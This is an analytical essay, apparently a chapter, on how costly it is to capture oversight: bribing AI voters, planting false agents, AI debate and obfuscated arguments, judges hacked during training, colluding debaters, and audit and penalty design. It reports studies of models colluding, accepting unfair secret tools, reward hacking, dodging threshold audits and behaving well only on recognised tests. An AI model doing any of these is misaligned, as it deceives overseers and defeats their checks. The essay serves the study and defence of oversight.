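Agents rewarded for agreeing are in a Schelling game if the reward affects how they vote. A promised reward may affect a model's vote even though the model has no use for money. Rewards in training clearly do, because rewarding agreement makes a model more likely to give whatever answer it expects from the others, whether or not it is true.

It also does if the agents' owners receive the payment, as in networks that weight AI scores by stake, because owners can change their agents' instructions. A P + epsilon attack, in which the briber owes nothing if the bribe works, could succeed against such owners.

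It is less clear whether telling an agent in its instructions that agreement earns points creates a Schelling game, since the agent can't exchange the points for anything. Cahyono's agents responded to points, and collusion did not start without them. Those points rewarded accuracy rather than agreement, so the experiment was not a Schelling game, but it suggests that points in a prompt could create one.

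One way to tell a bribe from a deception is to check whether the promise changes the vote. Suppose an agent rejects a payment, but approves it when the same request comes with a promise of 100 points. The facts are the same, so the promise worked as a bribe. The promise may cost the attacker nothing, because the agent usually cannot check whether the attacker has any points to give. A human reviewer would want better evidence that the bribe would be paid, so bribing a person takes more capital.

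A bribe could also be a tool or other advantage. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether 12 models would accept secret tools that gave them an unfair advantage over other agents. Some agents acknowledged the unfairness and accepted anyway. An agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept it without that description, so a test using only obvious bribes could make a model look safer than it is.

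Penalties may deter models less reliably than slashing deters people. When Cahyono deducted 10 points for each improper approval, pairs still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of rounds, depending on the model. Adding an audit message that named the violation reduced collusion to 19% for one model, but the other two stayed above 80%.

Designers can also reward an agent for changing another agent's estimate rather than agreeing with it. In Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), *From Competition to Coordination*, one copy of a model estimates the probability that a claim is true, and a second copy tries to change that estimate as much as possible with its arguments. On one test, average accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for one family of models but fell slightly for two others. The paper did not test the method against deceptive agents. Rewarding a large change could encourage deception,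 because a false argument may change the estimate more than a true one.

### What a correct consensus costs

A defender can keep a group of agents from settling on a false answer by paying for some that are more reliable. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) models a group of cheap agents that mostly copy the majority view among the agents they hear from. An attacker fixes some agents on a false answer, and the defender fixes others, called *correctors*, on the true one. If every agent hears every other and the remaining agents start evenly divided, the true answer wins when correctors clearly outnumber the attacker's agents.

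The contest can therefore favour the side with cheaper agents. If the attacker can plant six false agents for $10 each, the attack costs $60. If correctors cost $100 each, the defender needs at least $700 for the seven required to outnumber them, and more for a comfortable margin.

Position can matter more than numbers when some agents have more connections than others. One test used 25 agents running on a small model, six of which held a planted falsehood. Giving the truth an even chance of prevailing took about seven correctors in random positions, but fewer than two in the best-connected positions. By the same reasoning, an attacker would need to take over fewer agents if they were the best-connected ones.

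Correctors also make mistakes. In Itkin's model, a corrector that is right with probability *q* has 2*q* − 1 times the influence of a perfect one, so a corrector that is right 75% of the time has half the influence. When the correctors were copies of a model that reasoned about each question, their errors had a correlation of about 0.41. Ten such correctors would count as 2.1 independent votes under the earlier formula.

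For checking facts, Itkin recommends many medium-sized correctors over a few large ones, because accuracy stopped improving much beyond a fairly small model size. This makes sense for accidental errors, but if the correctors are all copies of one model, an attacker who finds an input that misleads one can mislead them all.

A false consensus is easier to prevent than to reverse. Suppose each agent hears from five others and the attacker controls 10% of the group. If opinion starts evenly divided, slightly more than 10% of the agents must be correctors for the truth to prevail. If everyone else already believes the falsehood, about 32% must be correctors.

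These costs apply to agents that copy one another. When Itkin gave the agents full evidence about each question, they relied on that evidence instead of on their neighbours, and the correctors' positions no longer mattered.

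## Judges of AI debates

The cost of capturing a debate judge is mostly the effort and computation needed to find a convincing false argument, plus the risk that the other debater exposes it. Rebuttals from the other debater raise this cost in some experiments and make little difference in others. If the judge is a model that never changes, an attacker can reuse a method of misleading it, so the effort per use may be small even if the method was hard to find.

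### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems receive a question, and each chooses its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum contest, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

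In one example, two AI systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point the debaters treat as decisive, rather than everything about both places.

Irving and colleagues' debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They were writing about training, but applied to the cost of capture, the claim means that misleading the judge should take more effort than exposing the attempt. A debater that lies would then usually lose, and training would teach both systems to be honest.

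Theory gives this hope some support. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with very little computing power can settle extremely hard questions. Suppose the first debater says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the second disagrees. The first gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the second says which count is wrong. They then split the disputed half in the same way. After 20 halvings only one number remains, and the judge has to check whether it is prime.

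Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Unlike debaters that use words, which can lie about almost anything, these debaters could not lie about the pixels.

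### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate fails if a lie is easy to write and very hard to refute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

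RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, shows how a debater can make a false argument that is hard to refute. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below a certain size and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which takes vastly more computation than the quick test.

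The judge then hears one side say that there must be a flaw somewhere and the other say that every step looks fine. A long but correct argument can produce the same exchange if the dishonest side claims that it has a flaw. If a false argument has a million steps and a single mistake, an opponent who can only pick a step at random will expose it once in a million debates, which is too rare to deter anyone.

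### Two replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the first debater write out every step. The opponent points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

If the original computation takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs about *T* × log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step computation, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

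This assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. If their answers vary, the work required also depends on *K*, a measure of how strongly small changes in those answers affect the conclusion. The honest debater then needs about *K*² × *T* × log *T* steps, and the number of human judgments grows with *K*². The constants are also large, so even with *K* = 1 the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to a single disputed question, which makes it a proof of principle rather than a practical design.

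The method also requires a complete argument that people could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own computation was short. The theorems don't cover judges who are consistently wrong about some questions.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debaters skip most of the steps. One debater, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. The prover earns points by picking an estimate and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that smaller claim, until a human judgment settles the last one.

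Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Nine of these estimates are off by only ten percentage points, and the prover cannot tell which estimate is badly wrong, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

An honest prover has to be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, but it can then beat an estimator with any amount of computing power. An honest estimator needs more computing power than a dishonest prover, by a factor that grows no faster than

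*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / *η*²

Here *q* is the number of smaller claims at each level, *d* the number of levels, *n* the length of the question and *η* the margin of error. Doubling *q* from three to six makes the factor about a thousand times larger, so the method suits only arguments that divide into a few smaller claims at each level.

The prover's argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in its supporting claims rarely change the conclusion. A conclusion supported by 400 out of 600 studies would still hold if a few of the studies were wrong, but a proof with 600 steps fails if one step is wrong. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its conclusion even if it is true. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments.

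The guarantee holds on average, not for every question. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one using true answers that nobody would have, so training would need to find the estimator some other way. A July 2026 correction to the paper fixed an error in the main theorem caused by its definition of stability.

### Whether debate helps the judge

Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about a text that the debaters could see but the judge could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker model judges, and more persuasive debaters helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, coding and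 logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy and did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

Some of the early gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Consultancy was also a weak baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

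*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its answer, and the judge saw the whole problem. In the debates, a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. The last column shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

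| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
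| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results, because it was about nine points for both the first and the third pair, and the critic helped only the first. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

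Where the critic helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This error matters most for capture, because an attacker usually wants a false approval. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate worked best of the four at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four worked less often as the system became stronger.

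More persuasive debaters can help judges reach the truth. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), researchers evolved debating strategies over 15 generations, keeping those that won most often. Judges became more accurate on new questions as the debaters improved. The researchers call this relatively weak evidence that perfect debaters would lead judges to the truth.

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left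 it at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate improved people's accuracy modestly. They were choosing between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and after the debate they were still wrong in 42% of cases. A weighted combination of several people's votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

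Style can also sway human judges. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and slanted presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side it favored, whether or not that side was right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can establish the right claim and still influence how the judge interprets the evidence or decides later questions, so the value controlled can be larger than the value of the verdict.

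Debate judges probably control little for now. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

### The judge that "can't be bribed"

Model judges might still seem safer than human ones because they have no use for money, an argument that a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* makes about betting contracts. Its author, Andrew Hall, is a Stanford professor who works with a16z's research lab and advises blockchain projects. Hall proposes naming a model and prompt for each contract in advance and recording them on a blockchain so that nobody can change them later. He writes that such a judge "can't be bribed." Unlike the UMA voters who settled the Ukraine mineral bet, it owns no tokens.

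A model can't spend a bribe, although a promised reward might still affect its answer. An attacker could also bribe the people who choose the model, write the prompt or publish the news that the model reads. Hall acknowledges that attackers could plant false stories or tamper with the training data, but expects this to cost more than bribing a committee member. That is plausible for a single contract.

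Hall also argues that the model need not be perfect if it is predictable, because traders can allow for its tendencies. Predictability also helps attackers, who can practise on the same model before the real case. Committing to a model in advance stops anyone from changing the rules to suit themselves, but then nobody can repair a weakness until the contracts that name the model have ended.

Suppose finding a method that misleads a fixed judge costs $10,000, using it costs nothing, and each case is worth $50 to the attacker.

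| Cases | Cost of capture | Value of the cases | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $50 | 200 |
| 200 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $5 million | 0.002 |

The attacker makes a profit of $40,000 over 1,000 cases, even though the judge passes easily, with a ratio of 200, when each case is tested separately.

Bribery differs because the attacker has to pay for each case. If a human judge wants $60 to decide a $50 case wrongly, the ratio of cost to value is 1.2, whether there is one case or a thousand. In this example, capturing the model costs far more than bribing the judge in one case, but far less than bribing the judge in a thousand.

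The result also depends on how soon somebody notices. If each use has a 1% chance of leading to the judge's replacement, the method lasts 100 uses on average and the attacker loses $5,000. With a 0.1% chance, it lasts 1,000 uses on average and the attacker makes $40,000. Evaluators should therefore compare the cost of finding a method with the total value of the cases the judge is likely to decide before being replaced.

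Adding more model judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

### Training against a judge

Judges are reused most heavily in training, where one judge may score many thousands of answers from the same model. Training also rewards answers that mislead the judge, and the developer pays for the computation that finds them, so no attacker has to look for a weakness.

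In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, using other models as fixed judges. Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 model-judge pairs, but the judges accepted more and more answers. In one pair, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

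One of the weaker judges at first accepted 45% of the smaller model's wrong answers. After the model had trained for only about 20 rounds, or roughly 1,250 answers, the judge accepted more than 70%. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were generally harder to mislead, as were larger judges within a family of models. When Wang rewarded the larger of the two trained models for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the training method was not the only problem.

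Debate can slow reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

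The critic can learn to mislead the judge. In early runs without limits on what it could submit, the critic soon won almost every debate by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the trained model became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections. A critic therefore makes the judge harder to capture only if training also restrains the critic.

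When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, a single critique gave it less protection, but letting the first debater reply nearly restored the trained model's accuracy. At least in mathematics, extra rounds of argument can partly make up for a less capable judge.

### Debaters that collude

Debate protects the judge only if each side has a reason to expose the other, so Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and the two could agree on lies that sound consistent.

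If the total reward is fixed, no secret deal can give both debaters more of it, but both may also value something outside the debate. Suppose a debater gains one point for winning and loses one for losing, and both debaters have learned to value the approval of an unsafe plan at five points. A debater that exposes the plan's flaw gains two points by winning instead of losing, but gives up five. It does better by staying silent, and neither debater has to offer the other anything in return. The same problem arises with human voters who have outside bets.

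The debaters are often copies of one model, which is the easiest way to make them about equally strong. Irving and colleagues want this because a much stronger liar could win with arguments its opponent cannot refute. But copies probably also share aims and blind spots, which could make collusion easier.

The doubly efficient protocol lets each debater question separate copies of the other that cannot communicate with each other. This makes it harder for a debater to keep its answers consistent when it lies, but it would not stop two debaters that independently favour the same lie.

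In a somewhat encouraging experiment, Kenton and colleagues told both the debater and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, then trained them as usual. The debater learned to ignore the instruction and ended up about as accurate as one that had never received it, though the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild, and an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim a model has learned.

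*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods in which a single AI system proves its claim to the judge. This removes the risk of collusion between debaters, but also removes the opponent that would point out flaws to the judge, so safety depends entirely on the method of proof.

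## Ways to raise the cost or reduce the value at stake

Some of the most effective defences against capture, such as vetoes and legal penalties, rely on a few trusted people, and an attacker may try to capture those people instead. Random audits also help, but they need severe penalties. If auditors check one decision in 20, deterring a corrupt decision worth $1 million takes a penalty of more than $19 million.

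### Budish's limit

Security without legal backing gets more expensive as there is more to steal. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, derives this from three equations.

A blockchain such as Bitcoin pays its operators a reward, *R*, for each block of records. New operators keep joining until their costs use up the reward. If they supply *N* units of computing power, and each unit costs *c* to run for the time it takes to add a block, then

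*N* × *c* = *R*

An attacker who outmatches the operators for long enough can rewrite recent payments, for example by taking delivery of goods and then erasing the payment for them. Suppose this costs as much as the honest operators spend on *K* blocks. An attack worth *V* then loses money only if

*K* × *N* × *c* > *V*

Since *N* × *c* equals *R*, the reward for each block has to satisfy

*R* > *V* / *K*

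For an attack on Bitcoin lasting a little over two hours, Budish puts *K* at about 20. The network would therefore have to pay operators 5% of the value at risk every ten minutes. Protecting against a $1 billion attack would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting against a $40 billion attack would cost about as much as the whole world produces in a year.

Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards and must always employ enough to fight off any robbers. An ordinary bank needs few guards because it can call the police, and robbers risk prison. The same police and courts protect thousands of other banks, so protecting one more costs little.

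On Budish's figures for Bitcoin, blockchain security would be about 2,500 times cheaper if attackers lost their equipment or stake as well as their running costs. Protection against a $1 billion attack would then cost about $1 billion a year, but this cost would still double whenever the value at risk doubled. A collapse in the currency would wipe out the attacker's capital, but would ruin honest holders too. Slashing, which confiscates an attacker's stake, can fail against an attacker with more than two thirds of the total stake, who can withdraw the deposits subject to the penalty before it takes effect.

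AI oversight that relies on deposits would face the same problem. Suppose anonymous reviewers vote on whether a company may release a model, and a false approval is worth $42 million to an attacker. If half the stake decides the vote, reviewers must lock up more than $84 million. Paying them a 5% annual return on that would cost $4.2 million a year. For an approval worth $500 million, the deposits rise to $1 billion and the annual cost to $50 million. Even then, the deposits protect the vote only if somebody can prove that a false approval was corrupt.

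A panel of named employees subject to ordinary criminal law costs about the same to run whether its decisions are worth $42 million or $500 million. But Budish's example of legal deterrence assumes that a court can identify cheaters perfectly, whereas a corrupt approval of an AI model may look like an honest mistake. Legal penalties also may not deter the largest bribes, because reviewers have only so much to lose. Courts can fine companies much more than individuals, which helps if the briber is a company. Dismissal is also an inexpensive penalty, but it doesn't deter reviewers whose own employer wants the false approval.

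### Snapshots and delays

The common defences change different sides of the ratio, and all of them cost something.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot of votes | Raises the cost by blocking last-minute borrowing | People who register late cannot vote |
| Timelock | Lowers extractable value if people can leave or cancel the decision | Urgent repairs have to wait |
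| Veto | Raises the cost because the attacker must also get past the vetoer | A few people can block a good decision |
| Spending cap or narrow powers | Lowers the value controlled | Large decisions need another route |
| Random choice of reviewers | Raises the cost of bribing in advance | The panel may lack the right expertise |
| Appeal | Raises the cost if the higher body is harder to capture | Disputes take longer |
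| Exit or forking | Lowers extractable value | Users must choose a side, and the community may split |

If Beanstalk had counted only tokens that voters already held the day before, its attacker could not have won with a loan that lasted a single transaction. But such an early snapshot of holdings shuts out defenders who learn of an attack too late. A DAO can reduce this problem by announcing a proposal several days before the snapshot. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 wait between one and seven days before voting starts, while eight don't wait at all.

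Attackers can also surprise defenders by voting at the last minute, as they did at Compound. The DAOs Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think measures like these would probably have defeated the Compound attack. The other 44 DAOs have no such protection.

A timelock delays a decision after the vote, which gives users time to withdraw their money before a bad decision takes effect. Nine of the DAOs that vote on-chain have no timelock, and the rest have delays of one to three days. The delay is useless if the attacker can remove it, as at Term Finance. A vote should therefore not be able to shorten the delay that applies to it.

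Delay also helps in Budish's model. If sellers waited long enough before handing over goods that an attack on Bitcoin took a week instead of two hours, the required reward would fall from 5% of the value at risk to 0.09%. However, every honest buyer would have to wait too.

In AI oversight, the cost of a delay depends on which decision is delayed. By the earlier estimates, holding back a new model for a week would cost its developer about $10 million to $115 million in sales. Delaying an AI agent's file deletions costs almost nothing, because the system can move the files to a holding folder and erase them a month later.

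### Vetoes and the price of a vetoer

The best evidence on vetoes comes from the ten attacks by token acquisition listed earlier. Five failed, and Pahari and colleagues credit each failure to a trusted party that could block the proposal. Yuan Finance also had a party with a veto, but it did not act, and the attack succeeded.

The paper implies that nobody had a veto in the other four cases. If so, attacks failed in five of the six cases with a vetoer and in none of the four without one. But this count is doubtful because Indexed Finance had no vetoer. Reclassifying it means attacks failed in four of five cases with a vetoer and one of five without. This still favours vetoes, but the sample is tiny, and DAOs that appoint vetoers may be better run in other ways.

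A veto gives an attacker a second target. The vetoer is usually a group that acts when enough of its members sign. With nine members, the number of required signatures has opposite effects on two kinds of attack:

| Signatures needed for a veto | Members to silence to pass a bad proposal | Members to win over to block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

A low veto threshold protects against theft but makes it easier for members to block good proposals in order to extort money. In the hypothetical DAO whose votes cost $14,000 to borrow, suppose a veto needs five signatures and an attacker must pay five members $100,000 each to stay silent. The cost of capture rises to $514,000, of which $500,000 comes from the veto. But the attacker may not need to pay members who overlook the proposal because it is disguised or submitted during a holiday.

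A DAO can avoid this weakness by requiring trusted people to approve each decision instead of only allowing them to stop it. In the 24 DAOs that vote outside the blockchain, a proposal normally fails if the people responsible for carrying it out do nothing. An attacker must persuade them to sign, which leaves evidence. SuperRare, a digital art market, elects its signers and checks their identities, so a corrupt signer can be prosecuted. However, signers can also use this power to ignore an honest majority.

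Two of these DAOs, SuperRare and CoW Swap, let anyone report the result of a vote, backed by a deposit. If somebody disputes the report, UMA's token holders decide. This reduces reliance on the signers, but the cost of capture now depends partly on UMA, whose voters have made contested rulings.

### Caps and random reviewers

A spending limit works even if the attacker controls every vote. In the grant panel at the start, a $150,000 limit made a $180,000 attack unprofitable. The limit has to apply to total spending over a period as well as to each decision, or the attacker can make many small decisions. The agent in the earlier example had a limit of $5,000 per payment but could still spend $1 million a day.

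A release panel can limit its own power by first approving a model for only a few customers. If the first stage covers 5% of expected sales, a false approval that would have been worth $42 million in the first month is worth about $2.1 million. The panel can look for problems before its next decision. A staged release does little against an attacker who wants to steal the model or misuse it once, since a single customer account might be enough.

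Choosing reviewers at random makes it harder to bribe them in advance. Suppose a regulator has 100 qualified reviewers and draws five for each case after the developer has submitted it. To have a 90% chance of controlling at least three of the five, an attacker must bribe about 75 of the 100. At $50,000 each, this costs $3.75 million, compared with $150,000 to bribe three members of a panel known in advance. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 14% to 98%.

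The draw gives little protection if the attacker can identify and reach the five reviewers afterwards. The attacker could also promise in advance to pay only the reviewers who are drawn. The regulator therefore needs to keep the names secret or leave little time between the draw and the decision.

It also needs to stop companies from withdrawing a case when they dislike the panel. In the earlier pool of 20 reviewers, a random panel had a lenient majority about 9% of the time. A company that could try ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting such a panel at least once. Drawing from a pool of AI agents adds no protection if they are all copies of one model, because the attacker knows which model will decide.

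### Appeals and forks

An appeal makes capture harder if the attacker has to control both the first body and the one that hears the appeal. But if both sides can appeal, the attacker needs to control only the final body, so that body should be the hardest to capture. Allowing appeals only against approvals would force someone who wants a dangerous model approved to capture both bodies, but it would leave developers no remedy against a corrupt or mistaken refusal.

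Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, proposes a way to appeal the result of a Schelling game without a higher court. After each vote, the system freezes voters' deposits for an hour. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can then challenge it by putting down 50 times the normal reward. A challenge splits the system into two copies, or *forks*, one for each answer, and users decide which copy to keep using.

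If the normal reward is $10, a challenger risks $500. In the copy where the challenger is right, voters who gave the wrong answer lose $100 each, and their deposits pay for the challenger's profit. An honest voter who is the only one to challenge a false majority gains $550, including a $50 reward for voting correctly. This means the P + epsilon attack is no longer free. The attacker can promise voters more, but will owe them the money if users keep the honest copy.

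Forking also limits what an attacker can gain, because control of an abandoned copy is worth little. Buterin concedes that the calculation relies on the generous assumption that users will quickly abandon the false copy. Users also have to judge each dispute for themselves. To keep this manageable, ordinary votes would settle most questions, and the system would split only after a challenge.

Some users of the vote, such as a car or a program, cannot determine which answer is true. Buterin suggests that they could follow the copy whose currency has the higher market price, since people will pay more for the currency of the copy with the true answer. An attacker could push up the price of the false copy's currency for a while, but would have to outbid everyone else and would be left with nearly worthless tokens.

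Forking also requires the voting system to have narrow powers, because a fork can copy the system's records and currency but not anything else it controls. If a captured panel holds $1 million in a bank account, only one of the two copies can have the money. Forking could work for a body that publishes safety ratings of AI models, because users could move to a copy with the same records and honest reviewers. It would not help after a captured panel had released a dangerous model.

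### How large a penalty has to be

An audit reduces what an attacker expects to gain and adds a possible penalty. Suppose a corrupt decision brings a gain of *g*, auditors catch it with probability *p*, and an offender who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of *S*. The expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *S*

Deterrence requires this to be negative, so

*S* > *g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

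For a gain of $1 million, the penalties are:

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $99 million |
| 5% | $19 million |
| 20% | $4 million |
| 50% | $1 million |

If the offender keeps the gain even when caught, the condition becomes *S* > *g*/*p*, which requires a penalty above $20 million when the chance of being caught is 5%. That chance can also be lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors check 5% of decisions but recognise corruption only half the time, the penalty must exceed $39 million, even if the offender forfeits the gain when caught.

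Few reviewers have $19 million to lose. If dismissal and disgrace would cost a reviewer $2 million, auditors must catch more than a third of corrupt decisions to deter a $1 million bribe. Large penalties also frighten honest reviewers. If auditors check 5% of decisions and wrongly convict 1% of the honest people they check, a $19 million penalty costs an honest reviewer an expected $9,500 per decision. Reviewers might then demand more pay or refuse to approve anything.

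### Audits and penalties for AI models

A penalty during an AI model's training is a low score, which makes the behaviour less likely in future without having to deter the model. After training, a low score has no effect, but the developer can still retrain or withdraw the model, and a court can fine its owner. A model that has learned to pursue its own aim might not be deterred by any of these.

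A developer can set the penalty in training to any number, so it could try to save on audits by making them rare and the penalties severe. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small model trained to score well with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Each audit replaced the reward model's score with one from two stronger reward models, and subtracted a fine if the original score had been far too high. The researchers kept the product of the audit rate and the fine constant, and measured how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to those from before this training.

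| Answers audited | Relative size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

An offender who cared only about the average fine would respond the same way to all three audit rates. In training, however, rare, very large fines let a few answers dominate each update, which probably explains much of the difference. The experiment used a model with under two billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems.

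Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. This gave the best result, 73.1%, though it audited more answers than planned. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, which suggests that the model was learning to avoid audits. The effect was small enough to be due to chance, but a model can't avoid random audits this way because they don't depend on a threshold.

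Penalties can also weaken the auditor's reason to look. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a *solver*, which may give bad answers, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to check them. At the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour,

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

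share of answers audited = solver's gain from cheating / (reward for honesty − reward when caught)

Suppose the auditor earns 10 points for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses 2 for a false alarm. Then 75% of answers are honest. If the solver gains 1 point by cheating and loses 5 when caught, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty to 10 cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves the share of honest answers at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 40 points increases that share to about 93%.

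Real models may never settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, one model, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that the program would fail. With adjustable rewards, 28.6% of the solver's responses were wrong programs, compared with 59.8% under the best fixed-reward method. On a separate set of 400 problems, 56.8% of responses were wrong programs with adjustable rewards and 84.0% with a simple fixed reward. But the solver trained with adjustable rewards also declined more often and solved fewer of those problems than the fixed-reward version. Each method had only one training run.

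The necessary penalty also depends on how much the model could gain honestly. A model facing an impossible task can get a good score only by cheating. If it could earn 80% of the full score by proving that the task is impossible, cheating would gain it only the other 20%, and the necessary penalty would fall by 80%. Somebody would have to check the proofs, or models would learn to call difficult tasks impossible.

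### Who audits the auditor

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, software ran the programs and showed whether the auditor was right. Most oversight has no such way to check, so somebody has to audit the auditor. If AI auditors check 5% of 10,000 decisions and people recheck 5% of those 500 audits, people review only 25, which is affordable.

If an attacker has captured the AI auditors, however, only the human checks can catch a corrupt decision. The chance of an effective check falls from 5% to 0.25%, so deterring a $1 million gain takes a penalty of more than $399 million instead of $19 million. People should also recheck a random sample of decisions that the auditors never examined. Rechecking 100 of these would raise the chance of a human check to about 1.25% and lower the necessary penalty to about $79 million.

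Overseers could also hide from a model whether a task is real or a test. According to *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, this could lead some misaligned AI systems to reveal themselves and others to behave as the overseer wants. A system that can't tell which tasks are tests has a reason to behave well on all of them. If it can recognise the tests, it can behave well only on those, and only the ordinary audits could then catch it on a real task.

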